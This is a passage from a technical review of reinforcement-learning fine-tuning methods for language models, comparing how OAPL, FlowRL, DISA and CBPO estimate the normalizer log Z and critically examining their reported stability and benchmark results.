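This failure is puzzling because OAPL, the off-policy successor to A*-PO, trains stably on much older responses and also centres rewards with a log-mean-exp estimate. OAPL is a form of mirror descent, since the policy that generates the responses serves as the base model until it is next replaced.

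Ritter and colleagues compared it with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, replacing the sampling policy every 50 updates. OAPL did better on three sets of competition problems and kept its responses more varied. It also stayed stable when they doubled the interval to 100. In a second experiment a 14-billion-parameter model learned programming from just two large batches of responses, with about 400 updates on the first. It matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a GRPO-trained model with the same starting point, after about 200,000 training responses instead of 650,000. (The OAPL result is the best of four checkpoints, which flatters it a little.)

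*KARL* (2026) applied OAPL to search agents built on a large mixture-of-experts model, in at most three rounds, and reports stable training without the usual corrections for old data. It drops prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, because the estimate then equals the common reward, every centred reward is zero, and the regression only keeps the policy where it is. *KARL* also splits long searches into segments and gives each one the whole search's reward minus the estimate for the original prompt. This is a further approximation, because the exact target for a segment depends on the soft optimal values at both its start and its end.

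One difference between OAPL and the unstable version of Xu and colleagues is that OAPL counts each response towards its own baseline. As in A*-PO, the baseline estimated from a group of $G$ responses is at least the highest reward in the group minus $\beta\log G$, so no centred reward can exceed $\beta\log G$. If the regression uses the same $\beta$, its targets never require the policy to make a response more than $G$ times as likely.

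Leaving the response out removes this cap. When one response succeeds and all the others fail, the leave-one-out estimate is 0, the centred reward is 1, and the regression asks for a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. For 16 responses with one success and $\beta = 0.05$, the target log ratios are:

| Baseline | Correct response | Each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-mean-exp, whole group | +2.8 | −17.2 |
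| Log-mean-exp, leave-one-out | +20 | −17.3 |
| Mean reward, whole group | +18.8 | −1.2 |
| Mean reward, leave-one-out | +20 | −1.3 |

Including the response in the mean reward hardly matters, since it only multiplies every centred reward by $(G-1)/G$. Including it in the log-mean-exp estimate completely changes the correct response's target by imposing an upper limit, but sets no lower limit on the targets of wrong responses.

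### The cap or the coefficient?

The evidence favours the choice of $\beta$ over the missing cap as the explanation for the collapse. OAPL's estimate uses a coefficient of 1 with groups of eight, so its cap is $\log 8 \approx 2.08$. Rewards of 0 or 1 can't differ by that much, so the cap never takes effect, yet OAPL is stable. The single-coefficient runs of Sakhi and colleagues collapsed even with the cap in effect. They used groups of four and included each response in its own baseline, which limited every increase to a factor of 4.

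A small coefficient in the estimate changes which responses the policy learns from. As long as the policy stays fairly close to $\pi_t$, each response's effect on the update is proportional to its centred reward. If half of a group is correct, a coefficient of 0.05 gives centred rewards of +0.035 for correct responses and −0.965 for wrong ones. The policy then learns almost entirely by making wrong responses less likely, which doesn't determine which responses should gain that probability. With OAPL's coefficient of 1, the centred rewards are +0.38 and −0.62, and with the mean reward they are +0.5 and −0.5. OAPL's estimate is never more than 0.13 above the group's mean reward. Although OAPL is derived from $\log Z$, as used in practice it is closer to Kimi's method than to the $\log Z$ version that collapsed.

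Sakhi and colleagues also attribute OAPL's stability to this closeness, but for a different reason. They say it keeps the implied probabilities from adding up to less than 1, which would mean a negative $\kappa$ in the Lambert equation. A negative $\kappa$ can't explain what went wrong for Xu and colleagues, because a leave-one-out estimate is independent of the response it applies to and is too low on average. The implied probabilities therefore add up to more than 1, and $\kappa$ is positive, which is the cautious side. Noisy estimates on hard problems and the lopsided centred rewards are more likely causes.

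The question is still open because none of these experiments changed only how a response's own reward was treated. They also differ in model, response length, reward scale and age of the data. Ritter and colleagues set the coefficient in the estimate only to 1 and 5, and tested neither a small coefficient nor the plain mean reward. Leaving responses out may well have worsened the results of Xu and colleagues, whose version failed even at larger $\beta$.

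Sakhi and colleagues propose subtracting $\bar r - \beta$, slightly less than the mean reward. In the loss formula this sets $d = -1$, a distance no policy can reach, so the loss pulls the policy back towards $\pi_t$ more strongly than in Kimi's version. Training stayed stable for $\beta$ from 0.1 down to 0.001 and for responses up to 256 updates old, but they compared the method only with single-coefficient OAPL. At $\beta = 0.001$ the shift adds only 0.001 to each centred reward, so Kimi's unshifted baseline might have done as well.

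### Group averages and value networks

Two other substitutes for $\log Z$ avoid both the exponential average and the built-in pull towards $\pi_t$. The first comes from trajectory balance with asynchrony, a method that Bartoldson and colleagues introduced in 2025 for training on responses from many machines at once. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the method replaces $\log Z$ with the group average of all the other terms in the residual:

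$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G\left[\frac{r(x,y_i)}{\beta} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}\right].$$

The method treats this average as a constant when it computes the gradient. Once the policy reaches the target, every term in the sum equals $\log Z$, so the average has no error even with two responses. Before that, its accuracy depends on how close the policy is to the target. Zhang shows that when the responses come from the base model, the average tends to $\mathbb{E}[r]/\beta + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ as the group grows, so it starts as Kimi's baseline and rises as the policy moves away from the base model. This is also the constant that minimizes the squared error, which removes the second term of the loss and leaves only the variance.

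The group average needs at least two responses to a prompt. With only one, the average equals the single term, so the residual is always zero and the policy learns nothing. Zhang avoids this by applying the same idea to single tokens, where the constant is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions and requires no further responses.

Richemond and colleagues (2024) instead train a second network, a value network, to predict the normalizer from the prompt. This approach goes back to Nachum and colleagues (2017). If the value network minimizes the same squared error as the policy, its ideal output for each prompt is the average above, taken over all responses instead of a small group. The network can work with one response per prompt because it pools information across similar prompts. But it needs extra memory and computation, which Ritter and colleagues give as a reason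 for estimating from groups. Its errors on unusual prompts also don't average out when the same prompt comes up again.

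## DISA and FlowRL: offline and learned estimates

A network that predicts $\log Z$ from the prompt can be trained alongside the policy or beforehand. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained the two together in *FlowRL*. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues argued for training the network beforehand. Their method, DISA, estimates $\log Z$ from a stronger model's responses, fits a network to the estimates and freezes it before policy training starts. Both papers write "β" for the tilt strength $\lambda$ and normally set it to 15.

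### Trajectory balance

FlowRL takes its loss from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to produce objects such as molecules with probability proportional to a reward. They treat probability as a flow. An amount $Z$ enters at the empty response and splits at every token according to the policy's probabilities, so the response $y$ receives $Z\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The flow is balanced when every response receives its unnormalized target probability:

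$$Z_\phi(x)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y)}.$$

Here $Z_\phi$ is the output of a network with parameters $\phi$. The trajectory-balance loss, which Malkin and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides:

$$\left(\log Z_\phi(x) + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \lambda r(x,y)\right)^2.$$

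This is the regression loss of A*-PO divided by $\beta^2$, with a learned value in place of the precomputed one. Zhu and colleagues prove that when responses come from the current policy, the average gradient for $\theta$ is twice the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$. As in A*-PO, $\log Z_\phi$ does not affect that average.

### What FlowRL's network learns

The loss in FlowRL's experiments is different, because the plain version gave exploding gradients on responses of up to 8,192 tokens:

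$$c\left(\log Z_\phi(x) + \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \lambda\hat r\right)^2.$$

The log ratio is divided by the response's length $|y|$. The reward $\hat r$ is normalized by subtracting the mean of its group of eight responses and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The factor $c$ is a clipped probability ratio that corrects for responses sampled from a slightly older version of the model. $Z_\phi$ is a three-layer network whose input is the average of the language model's final hidden states over the prompt.

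Dividing by length changes the target. For a fixed set of normalized rewards, the loss is zero when

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = |y|\,\big(\lambda\hat r - \log Z_\phi(x)\big),$$

so a response of 1,000 tokens has an effective tilt strength of 15,000. That all but eliminates wrong answers. It also favours long correct ones: if the base model solves a problem half the time, mostly in about 1,000 tokens, a correct response of 1,000 tokens becomes twice as likely and one of 2,000 tokens four times as likely.

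The normalized rewards also change what the network can learn. For a given policy and $c = 1$, its best output is the average of $\lambda\hat r$ minus the average log ratio per token. Because $\hat r$ averages zero in every group, this leaves only the negative of the average log ratio, which is zero at the start of training and stays small while the policy's token probabilities stay close to the base model's. By contrast, the constant that would allow zero loss is about 15 at a pass rate of one half. Kim and colleagues, who could read pass rates off their learned normalizer, used plain rewards of 0 or 1.

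With $\log Z_\phi$ near zero, the largest term in FlowRL's update is $\lambda\hat r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta/|y|$. Apart from the constant $\lambda$, this is GRPO's update before clipping. FlowRL's results may therefore come more from its clipping and its weak pull towards the base model than from an estimate of $Z$. Zhu and colleagues found that removing the factor $c$ lowered average accuracy from 35.6% to 26.7%, a larger difference than that between FlowRL and GRPO on the same model.

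The advantage over GRPO varies a lot between papers. These are average accuracies on five or six mathematics benchmarks:

| Source | Model | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 38.3% | 48.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 32.8% | 33.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.1% | 27.1% |
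| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% | 36.5% |

Kim and colleagues also replaced the learned value with an average over each group, as trajectory balance with asynchrony does. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this version of FlowRL learned faster and reached higher accuracy than the original.

### DISA's three stages

Wang and colleagues object that in FlowRL any error in $Z_\phi$ feeds into the policy's updates, and nothing measures that error separately. But $Z$ depends only on the base model, the reward and $\lambda$, so there is no need to learn it during training. DISA works in three stages:

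1. **Estimate.** A stronger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, writes eight responses to each of 17,000 training problems. The logarithm of each importance weight is $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - \log q + \lambda\hat r$, where $q$ is the stronger model. The log-mean-exp of the eight weights is the problem's label.
2. **Fit.** A two-layer network with 64 hidden units learns to predict the labels from a fixed embedding of the prompt, by least squares.
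3. **Train.** The network's output, now frozen, replaces $\log Z_\phi$ in the trajectory-balance loss, and the policy trains on its own responses. The stronger model's responses are no longer needed.

A stronger model is used because the base model rarely solves hard problems. The second stage is meant to smooth out sampling noise by pooling similar prompts.

### What an error in log Z does

Let $\eta$ be the frozen value minus the true $\log Z$. The expression inside the square is then $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi^*) + \eta$. As in A*-PO, a policy can have zero loss on every response only if $\eta = 0$, and the only policy that does so is then the target $\pi^*$.

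When the responses come from the policy itself, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi}{\pi^*}\right)^2\right] + 2\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \eta^2.$$

Wang and colleagues prove that the target remains a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but they show that it may no longer be the minimum. Their counterexample is the two-response problem worked by hand at the start, where the target is (2/3, 1/3). With $\eta = -2$, the loss at the target is $(-2)^2 = 4$. For the policy (0.9, 0.1) it is

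$$0.9\left(-2+\log\frac{0.9}{2/3}\right)^2 + 0.1\left(-2+\log\frac{0.1}{1/3}\right)^2 \approx 2.60 + 1.03 = 3.63.$$

Other policies do better still:

| Policy | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Target (2/3, 1/3) | 4.00 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 3.63 |
| Always the first response | 2.54 |
| Always the second response | 0.81 |

The policy that always gives the lower-reward response has the lowest loss. Near the target, the loss is approximately $\eta^2 + (1+\eta)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, so the target is a local minimum if $\eta$ is above −1 and a local maximum if $\eta$ is below −1, which happens when the estimate of $Z$ is less than 37% of its true value.

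Ordinary training doesn't go down this slope, because its gradient treats the sampled responses as fixed, as in the proof by Zhu and colleagues. The calculation above also includes the policy's effect on which responses are sampled. Without that effect, the average update points towards the target for any $\eta$. It would move the policy (0.9, 0.1) back towards (2/3, 1/3) even though the loss rises on the way. The counterexample is a reason not to judge progress by the loss, but it doesn't show that on-policy training goes wrong.

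An error can still do harm in three other ways. First, it adds $2\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ to each response's gradient. These terms average to zero, but if $\eta$ is large they can outweigh the reward's contribution in a batch of ordinary size.

The average is no longer zero when the responses are old or come from another model. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average gradient then shifts by $2\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$, where $\mu$ is the distribution of the training responses. If the responses in the counterexample come from the base model, the fitted policy gives the first response a probability of about 0.56 instead of 0.67.

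Dividing by length also prevents the cancellation, even with fresh responses. The extra term becomes

$$2\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = 2\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\right],$$

so a value of $\log Z$ that is too low pushes the policy towards shorter responses, and one that is too high pushes it towards longer ones. Wang and colleagues state their theorems for the loss without division by length. They mention that some implementations do divide, but not whether theirs does. They also describe the source of $\log Z$ as the only difference between DISA's training loss and FlowRL's, and FlowRL's does divide by length.

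The last theorem bounds how much estimation error can change the loss. If $\sigma$ is the root-mean-square error of the frozen values and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss with the exact $\log Z$, the loss with the frozen values differs from $\mathcal{L}$ by at most $\sigma^2 + 2\sigma\sqrt{\mathcal{L}}$. The bound applies only to the loss, and the counterexample shows that the loss may reveal little about the policy.

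### Accuracy and diversity

On Qwen3-4B-Base, DISA averaged 65.5% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 64.8% for FlowRL, 62.7% for GSPO and 49.4% for GRPO. On Qwen2.5-7B, DISA averaged 33.5% and FlowRL averaged 33.2%.

DISA's lead of 0.7 points on the first model comes from a single exam, AIME 2025, which has 30 problems. DISA scored 59.2% on it and FlowRL scored 53.3%. On the other five benchmarks, FlowRL is ahead by about 0.3 points on average. The paper also compares DISA with supervised training on the stronger model's correct answers, using the same model and benchmarks. In that comparison DISA averages 61.3%, which is below FlowRL's 64.8%. The two averages for DISA differ by six times its lead over FlowRL. These results support the claim that DISA roughly matches FlowRL, but not that it does better.

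Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the diversity of solutions to 60 AIME problems from 1 to 5. The base model scored 3.90, DISA 3.72, FlowRL 3.40 and GRPO 3.02. The rating instructions came from FlowRL and were written for 16 solutions per problem, but GPT-4o-mini received only eight. Under the instructions, a problem scores 3 if seven to ten solutions share the most common approach, so even eight identical solutions would earn a 3. GSPO averaged 2.97, below that score, so GPT-4o-mini evidently didn't apply the instructions strictly. The order of the methods may be right, but the gaps between their scores are hard to interpret.

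### A weaker proposal

When Wang and colleagues replaced the 235-billion-parameter proposal with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, DISA's average fell from 65.5% to 37.1%. The base model scores 29.7% before training. They attribute the drop to higher variance in the estimates, because a weaker model generates fewer good responses.

Their regression results make this hard to believe. With either proposal, the fitted network reached a mean squared error of about 0.005 on validation data, a typical error of 0.07. A network that sees only the prompt can't predict the sampling noise in labels it hasn't trained on, so noisy labels would have produced a large validation error. The low error is therefore evidence against label noise, provided the validation prompts were held out, but Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that the regression worked and conclude that label noise must be to blame.

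An error of 0.07 is also surprisingly small for weights of this kind. Suppose the base model assigns the stronger model's tokens log-probabilities that are 0.2 lower, on average, than the stronger model does. A response of 2,000 tokens then has a log ratio of about −400, and longer or shorter responses would move the label by hundreds. With rewards of 0 or 1, the true $\log Z$ lies between 0 and 15. A small network could hardly predict such labels to within 0.07 from the prompt alone. Dividing the log ratios by length would bring them to a suitable scale, but the published formula for the weights doesn't do this, and the resulting average would no longer estimate $Z$. The paper doesn't report the range of the labels.

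The labels could also vary little and still be far too low, if all eight responses to every problem miss the kinds of text that make up most of $Z$. The smaller model isn't clearly the worse proposal in this respect. A good proposal is close to the tilted base model, and a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family may be closer to it than one with 235 billion parameters.

### Rewards normalized in two different groups

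Reward normalization adds another error. DISA computes the frozen label from rewards normalized within the proposal's group of eight responses, but its training loss uses rewards normalized within the policy's group. If seven of the proposal's eight responses are correct, each correct one has a normalized reward of 0.38. If only one of the policy's eight is correct, its normalized reward is 2.65. Multiplied by 15, these are 5.7 and 39.7.

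If all eight responses are correct, every deviation from the mean is zero. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so all eight get a normalized reward of 0 and the label contains only the probability ratios. This must have happened often, because Wang and colleagues mention that about 120,000 of the proposal's responses were correct, out of 136,000 if there were eight for each of 17,000 problems. At that rate, at least a third of the groups would be entirely correct.

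The theory avoids the problem by assuming one fixed rescaling of the reward for each prompt and counting any departure from it as estimation error. In practice that error can be tens of units, and it doesn't shrink as the policy trains.

### The collapse at tilt strength 20

On programming tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, Wang and colleagues tried three tilt strengths:

| Tilt strength $\lambda$ | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
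|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 3.8% | 25.8% |
| 10 | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| 15 | 31.8% | 45.3% |
| 20 | 13.8% | 28.3% |

They attribute the collapse at $\lambda = 20$ to a sharp rise in the relative variance of the weights. But with rewards of 0 or 1, that variance levels off well before $\lambda = 15$. For a pass rate of 0.01 and base-model samples, $\mathrm{CV}^2$ is about 99 at both 15 and 20, because correct responses already account for nearly all of $Z$ at 15, and raising $\lambda$ further multiplies all their weights by the same factor. With samples from another model, the probability ratios add variance, but those ratios don't depend on $\lambda$.

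FlowRL had no such collapse. On mathematics with the same base model, Zhu and colleagues measured averages of 31.3% at $\lambda = 5$, 34.4% at 10, 35.6% at 15 and 35.1% at 30. This suggests that the strong tilt alone isn't the cause, although the tasks differ and the effect could be specific to programming. A mismatch between the frozen labels and the training rewards grows in proportion to $\lambda$ and could contribute, but it would not by itself produce a sudden drop between 15 and 20.

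### Eight responses checked against thirty-two

To choose the number of responses, Wang and colleagues drew a pool of 32 from the stronger model for each of about 500 problems and treated the estimate from the whole pool as the true value. They then drew smaller samples from the pool and measured the variance of the resulting estimates and their error relative to the full-pool estimate. Between two and eight responses, the variance fell by about 75% and the median relative error by about 50%. Going from eight to 16 reduced the error by only about three more percentage points, so they used eight.

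One would expect those percentages for almost any weights, because quadrupling the number of samples cuts the variance of an average by 75% and halves its typical error. Such a curve always flattens, whether the remaining error is small or large, so it can't show that eight samples are enough.

The comparison also favours larger samples, because they overlap more with the pool. A sample of 16 contains half of the pool, and a sample of 32 would match the pool's estimate exactly, even if that estimate were wrong.

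Most importantly, the pool omits any response that the proposal never produced. Consider a problem with a pass rate of 0.01 and a pool of 32 responses from the base model. In 72% of cases, all 32 responses fail. Every smaller sample from the pool then gives the same estimate as the full pool, so the measured variance and error are both zero. With $\lambda = 15$ and rewards of 0 or 1, the estimate of $\log Z$ is 0, but the true value is 10.4.

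A stronger model solves more problems, so it is less likely to miss every correct answer. But it may miss correct answers in the base model's style, which make up most of $Z$ because each term of the sum is weighted by the base model's probability. A fluent solution that the base model would almost never write adds almost nothing to $Z$.

For problems that the base model sometimes solves, a better test is to estimate $\log Z$ from the base model's pass rate $p$ and compare the estimate with a label computed from the same unnormalized rewards. With rewards of 0 or 1 and $\lambda = 15$, $\log Z$ is very close to $15 + \log p$ unless $p$ is tiny. At a pass rate of 0.1, 128 base-model responses are enough to estimate $\log Z$ to within about 0.3. The comparison would show directly whether eight weighted responses from another model give an accurate label.

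### Sampling without the tail

DISA samples responses from the proposal at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p 0.95. The low temperature makes likely tokens more likely, and top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches 95%. Wang and colleagues say they recomputed the log-probabilities with each model in inference mode, but they don't specify whether the recomputed values account for the temperature and the cut-off.

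If the values leave these settings out, the weights divide by the wrong probabilities. For example, if the proposal is the base model, the two log-probabilities cancel, and the estimate is the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ over low-temperature samples. It then measures the model's success rate under those settings, which may be higher or lower than under ordinary sampling.

Including both settings corrects the weights but can't restore the missing responses, and that loss compounds over tokens. If the excluded tokens hold 0.1% of the target's probability at each step, about 37% of the total is left after 1,000 tokens, so the estimate of $\log Z$ is too low by 1. At 1% per step, it is too low by 10. A strong model often puts nearly all its probability on one next token, and the cut-off may then leave only that token where the base model would have spread its probability over several.

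Cheng and colleagues sample at temperature 1 without a cut-off for this reason. Their method, CBPO, also freezes $\log Z$ before training, but it uses responses from the base model, so its weights contain no probability ratios.

### When a better estimate helps

CBPO trains on a growing store of solutions from another model, solutions from the base model, and every response the policy has generated so far. Most of these were not sampled from the current policy, so an error in $\log Z$ doesn't average out. CBPO uses $\beta = 0.2$ for both the estimate and training, whereas A*-PO uses two different values.

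Cheng and colleagues varied the number of base-model responses behind each estimate, keeping the training responses and the timing of the updates the same. The model was Qwen3-1.7B, and the scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Responses per estimate | Average accuracy | Solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42.4% | 66.5% |
| 16 | 44.2% | 69.1% |
| 24 | 44.6% | 68.7% |
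| 32 | 45.3% | 70.2% |

Accuracy did not level off at eight samples, whereas with A*-PO it did. The result also differs from that of Kruszewski and colleagues, who saw no clear benefit from using 128 samples instead of four. Training on old responses could explain the difference if it exposes the policy to errors in $\log Z$, since both of those methods train on fresh or nearly fresh responses.

It is hard to judge how reliable the smaller differences are. Over five training runs with the default 24 responses, the reported standard deviation on AIME 2025 is 0.06 percentage points. The score is based on 960 sampled answers, so one more correct answer changes it by 0.10 points. Even if the trained models were identical, random sampling of the answers should produce several times the reported variation. The steady rise of nearly three points from eight to 32 responses is more convincing than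 any single step.

The theory is little help in choosing the number of responses. Cheng and colleagues bound the bias of $\log\hat Z$ by the variance of the weights divided by $2N$. For 24 responses, this bound can be as large as 113, although $\log Z$ can't exceed 5 at this $\beta$. More responses also take more computation. With a fixed total of 40 generated responses per prompt, 24 for the estimate and 16 from the policy gave 44.6%, while 32 and eight gave 42.3%. Those runs also differed in when the updates began and how they were spaced, so the best split is still uncertain.
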